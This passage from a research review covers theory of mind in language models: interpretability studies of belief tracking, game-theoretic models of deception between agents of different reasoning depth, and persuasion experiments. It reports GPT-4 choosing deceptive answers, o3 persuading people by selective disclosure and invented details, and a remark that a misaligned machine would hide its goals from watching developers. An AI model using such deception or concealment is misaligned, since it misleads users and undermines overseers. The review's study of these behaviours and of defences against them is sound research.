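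Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction they had found with belief questions to questions about what the character would do. In false-belief stories, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 57%, so the direction carries over to some extent from reporting a belief to predicting an action. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the method to LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a video model, and again found heads from which a probe could read the protagonist's belief.

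An intervention like this shows what can influence the model's answer, but not how the model normally computes it, partly because the intervention may push the network into a state that no story would produce.

### How a model finds out who believes what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, avoided that problem by moving activity from one real story into another. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct finds the answer as follows:

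1. It tags each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee all get the tag "second". The tags for characters and objects appear in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's tag and the cup's tag beside the drink's own tag. This binds character, object and drink together, in layers 33 to 38.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their tags to the last token. Attention uses them to find the word with matching tags and brings back "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
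4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and bring it back. This is the answer lookback.

The strongest evidence comes from a prediction that would be strange on any simpler account. Prakash and colleagues used a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". They copied the activity at the last token of this story into the original one. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. In those layers, the activity evidently represented "first drink" rather than a particular word, and the first drink in the original story is beer.

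The model needs a third lookback when the story adds a sentence saying that Carla can observe Bob. It gives that sentence a tag, which later tokens use to retrieve information about Bob. Prakash and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's activity with its activity on a story in which Carla can see him. Replacing it at the sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing it at the question changed the answer after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they replaced both. This is expected if the tag at the sentence has to match the one at the question. The model seems to retrieve Bob's tag, though this is less certain.

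This is the kind of evidence about computation that Hu and colleagues ask for, but it covers less of theory of mind than the paper's title suggests. No character in the main stories has a false belief. Carla either knows what is in a container or doesn't, and the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if she doesn't. The first two lookbacks would work equally well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?", so only the third clearly concerns what one character knows about another's actions. Prakash and colleagues also report finding the mechanism in BigToM, the set that includes Noor's story and others with false beliefs. They examined 80 two-character stories for which the model had answered correctly, so the results don't show why models fail when they have more changes of belief to track, as in Ackerman's game.

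### Is the damage specific?

Researchers can also look for a mechanism by altering parts of a model and seeing which abilities suffer. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each weight in a model affected its answers to theory-of-mind stories. They took the weights with the strongest effect, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text, and set the remaining ones to the average of the other weights. Altering as little as 0.001% of the model's weights in this way lowered theory-of-mind scores considerably, while altering random weights did not.

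The stories came from Kosinski's tests, in which each scenario has two false-belief versions and six true-belief controls. Averaging the reported scores separately for the two kinds shows that the damage was uneven.

| Model | False belief: before → after | True belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0% → 26.0% | 63.3% → 56.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.8% → 80.0% | 55.2% → 42.3% |
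| Qwen2-7B | 38.8% → 38.8% | 73.3% → 50.8% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67.3% → 67.8% | 60.0% → 62.0% |

In Llama-3-8B, performance fell most on the false-belief tasks, as expected if the altered weights were specific to false beliefs. But in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, it fell only on the control tasks. The altered models were also worse at copying text, and most scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues tried a range of settings for each model and reported the most damaging one, which probably exaggerates the typical effect.

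They trace the damage to rotary position embedding, a common method of encoding where each word stands in a text. Altering the weights disturbs this encoding, so the model attends to the wrong words. Jamba does not use the method, and its scores did not fall. A model that loses track of word order will have trouble with a recipe as well as with a story in which somebody leaves before an object moves. The study therefore shows that theory-of-mind answers depend on tracking positions, but it gives little reason to think the altered weights are specific to theory of mind. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, went further in an interview with Stevens News, his university's news service, suggesting that models use these patterns to form internal "beliefs".

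A better test of specificity compares beliefs with something similar that involves no mind. Suppose somebody photographs the projector remote in the drawer, and Tom then moves it to the cabinet. The photograph is now out of date in the same way as Ines's belief. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis by Sahin (2026), made this comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models that Prakash and colleagues examined. Sahin identified attention heads in the middle layers that track whether an earlier representation still matches the world. These heads mattered for both beliefs and photographs. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer.

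Sahin concludes that the model neither memorises stories nor has a mechanism used only for minds. A general mechanism for outdated representations can still attribute the right belief to Ines, and the definition of theory of mind used here doesn't depend on the mechanism, though a sceptic could take the finding as evidence against theory of mind. The mechanism may fail where Ines differs from an outdated photograph, because she can work out from an empty drawer that somebody has taken the remote, or refuse to believe what Tom tells her.

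*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) and *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also describe a shared mechanism, as their titles indicate. *Mechanist* (2026) reports more specialised parts. It studies how Pythia-1B, a small model, separates general knowledge, a personal belief and a belief attributed to someone else when the text states the beliefs explicitly. A single head in an early layer writes the attributed belief, and three later heads correct the personal one. Disabling random heads had little effect, so these heads matter more than others for the task, and the pattern appeared again in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo. Only a comparison such as Sahin's photograph could show that the heads matter specifically for beliefs.

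All the models in these studies are open-weight, because outsiders can't record or change the activity of a commercial model. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024, so the strongest models of 2026 may work differently. The model also has to be able to do the task, which excludes most of those that Trott and colleagues tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that models represent beliefs as distinct from reality, but that the link from these representations to planning is brittle and often has to be activated explicitly.

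### What the brain studies add

Neuroscientists had already faced the problem of telling whether a response is specific to beliefs. In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people's brains while they read stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs and other physical representations. Regions at the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ears, responded more strongly to the false-belief stories. Other laboratories now use this contrast as a localiser, a short test to find the region in each participant before the main experiment.

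Jamali and colleagues (2021) worked at a finer scale, recording single neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, in patients undergoing surgery. From the activity of some neurons, they could predict whether another person's belief in a story was true or false. Some of the activity also distinguished another's belief from the patient's own. This resembles what Zhu and colleagues did with probes. Neither brain study changed the activity it measured, so on that point the evidence from language models is stronger.

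In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) applied a theory-of-mind localiser to language models. They report evidence that theory of mind and the ability to work out what a speaker means draw on shared parts of the network. However, a contrast between two sets of stories will pick out some units in almost any large network, whatever those units compute, so using the same method on brains and language models doesn't make an attention head the counterpart of a brain region.

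Nobody doubted that Saxe and Kanwisher's participants could attribute beliefs, so the scans only had to show where in the brain this happened. But whether language models can attribute beliefs is disputed, and finding active units does not settle the question. Compared with the brain's different responses to beliefs and photographs, Sahin's result suggests only that the model's process differs from the human one.

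### Attributing a mind and working out what is in it

People who believe that their cars have feelings may be no better or worse than others at predicting where Sally will look. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, published on 30 July 2026, Kim, Street and colleagues tested whether language models' tendency to attribute feelings to objects is also independent of their ability to reason about others' beliefs. They used three small open models, Llama-3-8B and two versions of Gemma 2. They found a direction in the models' activity that separates claims to be conscious from denials, and steered the models along it. In a second condition, they instead suppressed an internal signal linked to the refusals that models learn in safety training.

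Steering raised the models' average rating of their own minds from 2.2 to 7.0 on a scale of 0 to 10, and of animals' minds from 4.0 to 7.5. Ratings for humans stayed at about 7. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two theory-of-mind tests and two other tests.

| Test | Accuracy before | Refusal signal suppressed | Steered towards consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, questions about minds | 78.6% | −1.4 | −4.3 |
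| HI-ToM, nested beliefs | 40.5% | +0.2 | −6.8 |
| MoToMQA, factual questions | 87.6% | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| MMLU | 64.1% | 0.0 | −2.1 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that these shifts leave theory of mind intact. That holds for suppressing the refusal signal, which also raised the ratings of non-human minds but did not significantly change any of the four scores. The conclusion is too strong for steering, because the fall on HI-ToM was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The fall on MoToMQA was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 11.4 points to a gain of 2.8, so a sizeable loss remains possible.

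Steering may have lowered the HI-ToM score by disrupting the model generally rather than by damaging its reasoning about beliefs. Kim and colleagues chose the steering strength partly to limit the drop in MMLU score, and used neither theory-of-mind test to choose it. HI-ToM also includes questions about where objects really are, so comparing scores on those with scores on the nested-belief questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

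Their results still show that a model's tendency to say that something has a mind can change a great deal while its ability to work out what a person believes changes little or not at all. Whether a chatbot claims to be conscious or denies having feelings may therefore be a poor guide to how well it models its user's beliefs. How separate the two are could depend on the model. Kim and colleagues mention that all the models they examined at the start of the project did worse on theory-of-mind tasks when claims of consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with each new release.

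## Deceiving an agent that models others less deeply, and how it can defend itself

A system that models a person's beliefs well can use the model to help her or to work out how to mislead her. Researchers have studied deception most precisely in small games between programs, where they know exactly what each player believes. In these games, the player with the greater depth of mentalising, or more levels of "I think that you think", usually wins.

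### Models inside models

The student looking for a food truck faced a POMDP, a planning problem in which some fact about the world is hidden. The simplest way to include a second agent is to treat its actions as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate the drawbacks with a game in which one door hides a tiger and another hides a prize. The player can open a door or first listen for a growl, which correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. If someone else may also be opening doors, a player who treats this as noise learns less from each growl, because the situation may have changed since the last one. The player also learns nothing about the other person, however long they play.

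Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's alternative is the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, in which each possible hidden state combines a state of the world with a model of the other agent. The model can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action. It can also include what the other agent wants and believes, on the assumption that the agent acts rationally. Those beliefs may be about the first agent, including its beliefs about the other agent, and so on.

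Suppose that only the other player's mind is hidden. After each exchange, an agent updates its beliefs as follows:

P(their character, their new belief) ∝ Σ P(their action | their character, their old belief) × P(their new belief | their old belief, my action) × P(their character, their old belief)

The sum runs over the beliefs the other player may have held before, and "character" covers what stays fixed, such as what they want. The first factor is ordinary inverse planning. The middle factor is new, and predicts how the other player will change their mind after seeing what I did. An agent that can calculate this for an action it has taken can also calculate it for actions it is considering, then pick the one that leads the other player to the belief that benefits the agent most.

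The nesting could go on for ever, so designers limit its depth. Even then, the calculation takes a lot of computation. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation by tracking a sample of the possible beliefs at each level, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible plans.

### Exploiting an honest inference

In one example, a sender repeatedly offers a receiver a share of some money. The receiver thinks that fair and greedy senders are equally common, and that 80% of fair senders but only 20% of greedy ones open with a generous offer. By convention, depths of modelling start at −1, for a player that doesn't model the other at all.

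| Depth | Player | Whom it models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Simple sender | Nobody | Opens generously 80% of the time if fair, 20% if greedy |
| 0 | Trusting receiver | Simple senders | Believes "fair" at 0.80 after a generous offer |
| 1 | Scheming greedy sender | The trusting receiver | Always opens generously |
| 2 | Suspicious receiver | Scheming greedy senders | Believes "fair" at 0.44 after a generous offer |

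The trusting receiver calculates 0.5 · 0.8 / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.80. If all greedy senders scheme, the correct calculation is 0.5 · 0.8 / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 1) = 0.44. The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly but uses the wrong figure for how often greedy senders open generously (0.2 instead of 1). The scheming sender relies on the receiver to update from that wrong figure.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the receiver can now commit to this sender, and committing is worth 1 if the sender is fair and −1 if it is greedy. The trusting receiver commits because it expects to gain 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, but on average it loses 0.11.

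A depth-0 receiver can't represent the scheming sender, because the sender's plan depends on a model of the receiver, and the receiver considers only senders who have no such model. Adding schemers to the senders it considers would make it a depth-2 receiver, but a depth-3 sender could plan around such a receiver. To model every opponent who models it, an agent would need a model that contained a complete copy of the agent, including that same model. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) attribute this limit to self-reference and conclude that more careful inference can't remove it.

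A receiver that can't reconstruct an opponent's reasoning may still be able to predict its behavior from experience. If the receiver met hundreds of senders and counted how many of the generous openers turned out to be fair, it would arrive at 44% without knowing why. This takes many encounters, though, and a deeper opponent that knows how the receiver learns may be able to manipulate the learning too. Game theorists usually avoid the hierarchy by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that a game can have several equilibria, and that an equilibrium gives no guidance once the other player departs from it.

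Alon and colleagues define deception by four conditions. The deceiver's policy must earn it at least as much reward as any other, make the victim favour a false belief, and lead the victim to act against its own interest. The deceiver must also model others more deeply than the victim does. This last condition seems too strict. Suppose nine in ten senders are fair, and the receiver knows that every greedy one opens with a generous offer. The receiver will still be 88% sure that a sender who opens generously is fair, so a greedy sender can mislead it without modelling others more deeply. When the deceiver does have greater depth, the victim also doesn't know how much to discount the offer.

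### Posing as a random sender

Alon and colleagues simulated this kind of exploitation in the iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

One kind of simple sender makes offers at random. The other tries to keep at least a set amount, either 0.1 or 0.5. It starts by offering almost nothing, then offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. The depth-0 receiver can usually tell from the first offer which kind it faces. It refuses the threshold sender's offers until they stop improving, but accepts whatever the random sender offers, since refusing doesn't change that sender's later offers.

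A depth-1 sender therefore pretends to be a random sender. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple self-interested sender would almost never make, and then drops to very low ones. The receiver keeps treating it as random, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, including a long run of 0.1s. Alon and colleagues report that the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much it wanted to keep.

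Bayes' rule only lets the receiver compare the hypotheses on its list, so "random" remains the best of the three even though it now explains the offers very poorly. Twelve random offers add up to 6 on average, and to less than 3 in under 1% of games. A sender that opens with 0.4 and then offers 0.1 every time gives the receiver a total of only 1.5.

### Noticing that no model fits

The ℵ mechanism adds the missing check. Alon and colleagues use ℵ, the Hebrew letter aleph, for opponents that an agent's model does not cover. The agent tests each type of opponent on its list in two ways:

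- Does the behaviour look typical of this type? For the ultimatum game, the program simulates 200 sequences of offers and compresses each with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. A run of identical offers shrinks much more than random ones do, so it stands out.
- Is the reward about right? The program compares the agent's total so far with the totals it would expect from this type.

If a type fails either test, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, it concludes that it can't model its opponent and stops basing its actions on beliefs about them. In the ultimatum game it switches to a grim trigger, refusing every offer from then on. This costs the receiver money too, since even 0.1 is better than nothing, but a deeper sender can foresee the refusals and has a reason to avoid them.

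Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the mechanism works. In their simulations, the deceiver still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and pay enough to keep the total plausible. When staying within the limits was no longer profitable, it made an offer that set off the alarm. The mechanism reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

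A lower ratio doesn't always mean that the receiver earned more. Without protection, it would get about 0.1 per round. Against the sender that wanted to keep only 0.1, the best settings doubled this. Against the sender that wanted to keep half, the receiver got less than 0.1 under every setting except the most lenient, because the refusals began so early. The outcome was more equal partly because the sender also lost a great deal. Alon and colleagues count this as deterrence, since a sender that foresees it has little reason to play, but a receiver that needs the money may not think deterrence is worth the lost earnings.

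### A defence that costs nothing

The second game is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins the other loses. One of two payoff tables, each listing the row player's winnings, applies for all 12 rounds. The row player may know which one, but the column player never does, and neither learns its score until the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
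| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 applies and the row player knows it. A simple row player expects the column player to choose at random, so it chooses the top row, which is worth 2 on average, over the bottom row, which is worth 0.67. A depth-0 column player infers from this that table 1 applies and safely picks the middle column. A depth-1 row player starts with the bottom row instead. The column player then infers that table 2 applies, picks the left column, and loses 4. The average gap between the two players was 7 points.

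A depth-2 column player recognizes the bluff and picks the right column, so the row player loses 2 in each round that it stays in the bottom row. The row player can't model an opponent that reasons this deeply, so it treats the unexpected choices as random mistakes and keeps playing as before.

With the ℵ mechanism, the row player notices that no opponent it knows would behave this way. It can use only the first test because the scores are hidden. It then switches to minimax, the policy with the best worst case. Here that means playing the top row, as an honest row player would. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and both end up with 0. The row player gives up nothing by defending itself because this game offers it a safe move, whereas in the ultimatum game it can defend itself only by refusing money.

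### False alarms and empty threats

This protection lowers the receiver's reward whenever the sender really is random. Even at the most lenient setting, the reward fell from 0.5 per round to about 0.4. The probability of a false alarm was below one half only at that setting, and was close to 1 at the strict ones. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is too aggressive.

On the best figures for both cases, the receiver gains 0.1 per round against the less demanding deceiver and loses 0.1 against a random sender. If it met only these two, the mechanism would help on average only if deceivers were more common than random senders. When deceivers are rarer, each alarm is also less likely to be correct. If one sender in ten is a deceiver, an alarm that goes off for every deceiver and for 40% of other senders will flag 10 deceivers and 36 others out of 100 senders, so only about one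 alarm in five will be correct.

With a grim trigger, even a false alarm leads to permanent retaliation. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, and note that a warning could be enough if the players can communicate. But a milder response would also deter less. The threat works because the sender is sure that the receiver will carry it out even though doing so hurts the receiver too, and a program can commit to that more firmly than most people can. A sender that doesn't know about the mechanism will discover the threat only when it is too late to respond.

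The simulated receiver also knows things it would rarely know elsewhere: the rules, the possible types of simple sender and how often they make mistakes. Any mismatch must therefore come from an opponent of a different depth, whereas in most real situations it is more likely that the model was wrong about something ordinary. A deceiver that perfectly imitates a modelled type also triggers no alarm, but it gives up most of the gain from deception, because imitating a random sender includes making generous offers.

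### Hiding preferences from an observer

An agent trying to learn what another wants can also be deceived. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, by Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), a buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches, infers what the buyer likes, and sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances to them and their prices.

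Suppose the orange is worth 9.5 to the buyer and the apple 0.5. The orange is 9 steps away and the apple is 1 step away. Each step reduces the buyer's payoff by 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both players always choose what seems best and that the seller starts with no idea of the buyer's taste.

| First choice | Value minus walk | Later price of the orange | Gain from buying it | Total |
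|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

A buyer that walks nine steps for an orange reveals that it is worth at least 9, and a trusting seller charges 9. The buyer can instead eat an apple it hardly likes, giving up 1 at first but saving 4 later. The simulated depth-1 buyers, which sometimes made mistakes, used this trick when one fruit was very close.

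A depth-2 seller expects the trick. When the apple is close, it ignores the buyer's choice and sets the same prices whatever the exact distance. When the buyer walks a long way for a fruit, it treats this as especially strong evidence. Scepticism keeps the seller from drawing a false conclusion, but it can't recover the information the buyer withheld. A depth-3 buyer found little left to exploit, so Alon and colleagues suspect that the benefits of deeper modelling level off, at least in games like this one. The amount of computation keeps growing. With ten possible models of the other player, an agent has to solve ten planning problems at depth 1 and a thousand at depth 3.

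A person in an assistance game has a reason to teach the machine because they share a reward, whereas the buyer has a reason to deceive. Both teaching and deceiving depend on anticipating what an observer will infer. Alon and colleagues therefore attribute the deception to theory of mind combined with conflicting interests, rather than to theory of mind alone. A machine whose goals differed from its developers' goals would have the same reason as the buyer to hide them while the developers were watching.

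### Suspecting too much

Modeling others more deeply is a disadvantage when the other player is simpler than the agent assumes. Suppose the suspicious receiver from the first example meets only simple senders. After a generous opening, it puts the probability that the sender is fair at 0.44, when the correct probability is 0.80. After a stingy opening, the correct probability is 0.20, but the receiver becomes certain that the sender is fair because it assumes all greedy senders open generously.

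Researchers call this over-mentalising. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of mistake in the ultimatum game. A depth-2 receiver took about five rounds to recognise a random sender, compared with two for a depth-0 receiver. It also mistook simple self-interested senders for random ones, because their very low opening offers did not fit a strategic sender posing as random, and it accepted most of what they offered. Since these senders offer more only after a refusal, the receiver never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake, and it earned little.

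Alon and colleagues propose over-mentalising as one possible source of paranoia, which other researchers have often linked to a deficit in theory of mind. The simulation only partly fits this proposal, because the receiver that loses most is too compliant. Evidence from people is also mixed. In *Two Sides of Theory of Mind*, patients with paranoid schizophrenia saw randomly moving shapes as less random than healthy participants did, but some results also suggested too little mentalising. The review *How does insecure attachment lead to paranoia?* found no association between mentalising and paranoia in the few relevant studies, which were too small to settle the question. An oversensitive alarm in the ℵ mechanism is another possible explanation, since it makes an agent suspicious without any deep model of the other player.

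An agent can avoid the worst of these mistakes by allowing for opponents of several depths. If the receiver assumes that half of greedy senders scheme, it puts the probability that the sender is fair at 0.57 after a generous opening and 0.33 after a stingy one. These estimates are less accurate than those of a receiver that knows how deeply greedy senders reason, but they are never absurd. This approach takes more computation, and the agent still needs to know how common each depth is. Alon's (2026) summary of this research, *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, names two unsolved problems: having the right model of the other agent, and adjusting one's depth to the opponent and the situation. GPT-5 seemed to make this adjustment in rock-paper-scissors.

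### People facing a more capable machine

None of these simulations included a person. Unlike the depth-0 receiver, people know that others deceive, and can suspect a trick without working out what it is. However, *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites research finding that people are generally poor at detecting deception and tend to assume that others are telling the truth.

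Depth may not be a machine's main advantage over people either. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average, and in the fruit game, reasoning beyond the first few levels brought little gain. A machine that knows far more than its user about medicine or investments could mislead her without reasoning many levels deep, just as a dishonest mechanic can. A check designed for differences in depth might still detect a problem, but only if she knew what to expect from an honest adviser.

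She usually doesn't know this. The receiver in the ultimatum game sees its reward after every round, while someone who takes advice about a pension may wait decades to find out how good it was. She is more like the players in the zero-sum game, who never saw their scores while they played and had to judge by behaviour alone. Her threat to walk away is also weak, because losing one user has almost no effect on a machine or its developer, while she may lose a service she depends on.

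Alon and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a similar check for language models that compares a model's output with what one would expect in the context. In their example, a person uses a model to manipulate others, and the penalty is losing access to it. This approach would be harder to apply against a model that deceives without a user's direction, because blocking its users wouldn't deter it.

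A developer or outside auditor could run the reward check better than a single user. Suppose honest advice turns out well 80% of the time, and a manipulative assistant's advice 77% of the time. Over 20 pieces of advice, chance alone typically moves the success rate by about 9 percentage points, so no user would notice the 3-point difference. Over 10,000, chance typically moves it by only 0.4 points, and the difference would be unmistakable. To establish the 80% figure, the auditor would still need outcomes from advice that was certainly honest and dealt with equally difficult questions.

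## Measuring whether language models persuade and deceive by modelling minds

In the simulated games of the previous section, researchers could be sure that the deceiver won by modelling its victim because they had programmed that model themselves. When a language model persuades someone, no one can be as sure how it did so. It may have inferred what the person believes and chosen the one fact that would change her mind. Or it may have repeated a good argument from its training data, sounded confident, or made so many points that one was likely to impress her. Each of these raises the score on a persuasion test, so a high score doesn't show that the model considered the listener's mind.

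Planning theory of mind includes finding out what a listener thinks before trying to change it. Researchers can test for this ability only in situations where stock persuasion tactics fail.

### Pointing to the wrong room

Thilo Hagendorff's *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024) was an early test of whether models can mislead someone on purpose. In one scenario, the model plans a burglary with an untrustworthy accomplice. One room holds an expensive item and another a cheap one, and only the model knows which is which. The accomplice asks where the expensive item is, and the model has to say which room it would point to to get that item for itself. GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer in about 99% of the simple scenarios. In harder ones, the accomplice expects a trick, so the model has to point to the expensive item and rely on him to disbelieve it. GPT-4 did this in about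 71% of cases when it reasoned step by step.

Hagendorff wrote new scenarios, so that the models could not just complete a familiar story, and tested separately whether they understood false beliefs. But a model could also get the right answers by following a short rule, which is to point to the room it doesn't want and switch if the other person has been warned. To exclude that rule, a tester would need a scenario in which the other person already knows what is in the rooms, so that pointing to the wrong one achieves nothing. Ackerman's game has a similar control, because a player who lies to an opponent who is already mistaken gains nothing and loses half a point. Hagendorff's question also gives the model its goal, so the results show what GPT-4 could do when asked, not how readily it would deceive unprompted.

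### A game that full disclosure loses

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, making nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five.

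The target is a program that is unaffected by charm or eloquence. It adds up each proposal's effects that it knows about, counting those it likes as +1 and those it dislikes as −1, and chooses the proposal with the highest total. If there is a tie, it keeps its earlier choice. It believes whatever the persuader tells it and answers questions about what it knows and likes, but never volunteers information.

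The values below fit one of their examples, in which the proposals concern AI policy, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target initially prefers C. The target likes all three things, and "unknown" marks the facts it doesn't know at the start.

| Proposal | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust | Total at first | After two disclosures | After full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
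| A | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins by telling the target that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. Either fact alone produces a tie, and the target stays with C. If the persuader also reveals both facts about B, the target chooses B, which is the best proposal for it. The winning persuader therefore deceives the target by telling it only selected truths, which leave it with the false belief that A suits it best.

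In one condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and likes. In the other, this information is hidden, and the persuader has to ask for it. Someone who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2 · (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never mentioning either of the two facts that spoil the game. The term in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up among the other seven. The probability peaks at 7.5% when n = 6.

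Moore and colleagues gave the game to 124 people and several language models. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games when it was shown the target's mental states. When it wasn't, it did no better than the 10% they had set as a generous estimate of chance. In 2026 Moore and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, o3, and compared its results with those of the same people. When the target's mental states were revealed, o3 won 65% of games and people won 22%. When they were hidden, o3 won 6% and people won 29%.

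In the hidden condition, o3 revealed 5.3 facts per game on average. By the formula, a player who reveals that many at random wins about 7% of the time, so o3 did about as well as if it had ignored the target's mind. People revealed only 2.5 facts per game. A player revealing that many at random would win between 2% and 5% of the time, but people won 29%. They also asked more questions about what the target knew or liked (6.1 per game, against 4.7 for o3).

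One published conversation shows how o3 could go wrong. It spent several messages praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust before asking what the target wanted. The target disliked both effects. The model then insisted that A's effect on safety was far larger than the others ("think 10-point swing"), although the game does not assign sizes to effects and the target does not take size into account. In another game, a person asked the target what it was choosing and what it liked, made two comparisons, and won.

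### What o3 was missing

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce choices, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves. They also list other possible causes. o3 may have trouble planning over many steps or keeping track of what it has learned. It may be accustomed to conversation partners who offer information freely. The target also relied on GPT-4o to recognise disclosures and questions, and when a person checked 74 messages, GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that contained a disclosure.

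In the revealed condition, o3 won 65% of games, so it could usually work out which facts would change the target's choice once it knew what the target believed and wanted. Its main weakness was getting this information and waiting until it had enough. That is a failure of planning theory of mind as defined here, but a narrower one than lacking any causal model of minds.

The human results don't fully fit the conclusion either. Being told what the target knew and liked should have made the task much easier, yet people did slightly worse with this information than without it (the difference was not significant). They seem to have had trouble working out which facts to reveal. Some people also won every game they played while others never won, so the average of 29% describes few of them.

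### When the target is a person

In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people. In the first, the targets were assigned likes and dislikes to role-play and offered a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the second, they acted on their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded.

| Target | Persuader | Mind hidden | Mind revealed |
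|---|---|---|---|
| Person playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

o3 now did at least as well as people everywhere. Its lead was significant when it could see the target's mind, but not when the target's mind was hidden (p = 0.103 for 51% against 34%).

These figures come from fewer than half of the completed games. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice, before any messages, did not match the preferences they were supposed to have. This removed 182 of 366 games in the role-playing experiment and 224 of 370 in the experiment with real preferences. The 94% comes from 18 games. When the excluded games were put back in, o3 kept its lead with revealed minds in both experiments. Its lead with hidden minds became significant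 in the experiment with real preferences, but not in the role-playing one after correction for multiple tests. It is therefore fairly certain that o3 persuades people at least as well as other people do in this game, but less certain that it does better when it has to find out what they think.

The model o3 persuaded half the people, though it could hardly ever win over the program, and it did so without asking much about people's minds or finding the right two facts to disclose. In the role-playing experiment, it asked only 0.4 questions about their minds per hidden game. Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen after the same disclosures. It would have gone along with the persuader in only 2% of the hidden games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

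This is partly because people are more obliging. They mention what they care about without being asked, and when two proposals look equally good, they may pick the one the other player wants, whereas the program never does. In 19% of the role-playing games, the human target made a choice that was better for them than the program's would have been, and in none was it worse, so they were not simply gullible.

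Invented detail may be another part of how o3 persuades. In a conversation about ocean energy, the target asked how proposal B would help marine life. o3 described light moorings, shielded turbines and a 2% share of revenue for restoring kelp and coral. It had made all of this up, because the game specifies only the direction of each effect. The target asked several more questions, received equally specific answers and chose B. A fluent language model can answer questions with plausible details without modelling what the other person believes.

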